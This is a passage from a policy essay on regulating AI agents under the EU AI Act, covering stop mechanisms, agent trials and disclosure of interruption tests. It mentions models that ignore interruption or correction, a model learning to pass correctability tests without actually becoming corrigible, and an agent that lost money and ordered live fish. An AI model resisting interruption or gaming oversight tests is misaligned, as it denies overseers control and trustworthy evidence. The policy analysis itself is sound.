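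By contrast, a model has no stop button, and whether it can distinguish the overseer from a rejected applicant posing as the head of personnel depends on how the vendor has set up the system. Where a model is used also affects its behaviour in ways its developer can't fully predict. When Anthropic had an improved Claude agent run a vending machine in its own offices, the agent did much better than in an earlier trial. But the same system at *The Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Good results in a developer's own tests would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another organisation.

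A duty to guarantee that the model is disposed to accept correction would be even worse, because nobody yet knows how to do that, and a model might learn to pass the test without becoming any easier to correct. If anyone can download the model, users could also train that disposition away. Vendors might also neglect their own controls because the model company has a certificate. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that American software companies have sometimes shifted the management of risks onto their users, and warns against separating responsibility from practical control. A certificate could also separate them, by shifting responsibility from vendors that control the mail queue to a model company that doesn't.

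These objections justify leaving the system's provider responsible for making sure that a stop takes effect. They are much weaker against requiring model companies to test how their models react to interruption and share the results with vendors. The tests would need to use several kinds of agent and interrupt tasks that the model had a reason to finish. If a vendor learned that its model ignored 3% of those interruptions, it would know that it had to cut off the agent's access from outside.

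Part of this would not need a new law. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XII as technology develops, so the Commission could add an entry on how the model responds to interruption and correction. The entry would not apply to open-source models without systemic risk, whose providers are exempt from this part of Article 53, although a vendor can run those models itself and test them freely. An annex about documentation also could not easily force a company to run new tests. But a company that hadn't run any would have to disclose that in its documentation, and a vendor choosing between two models would probably want to know.
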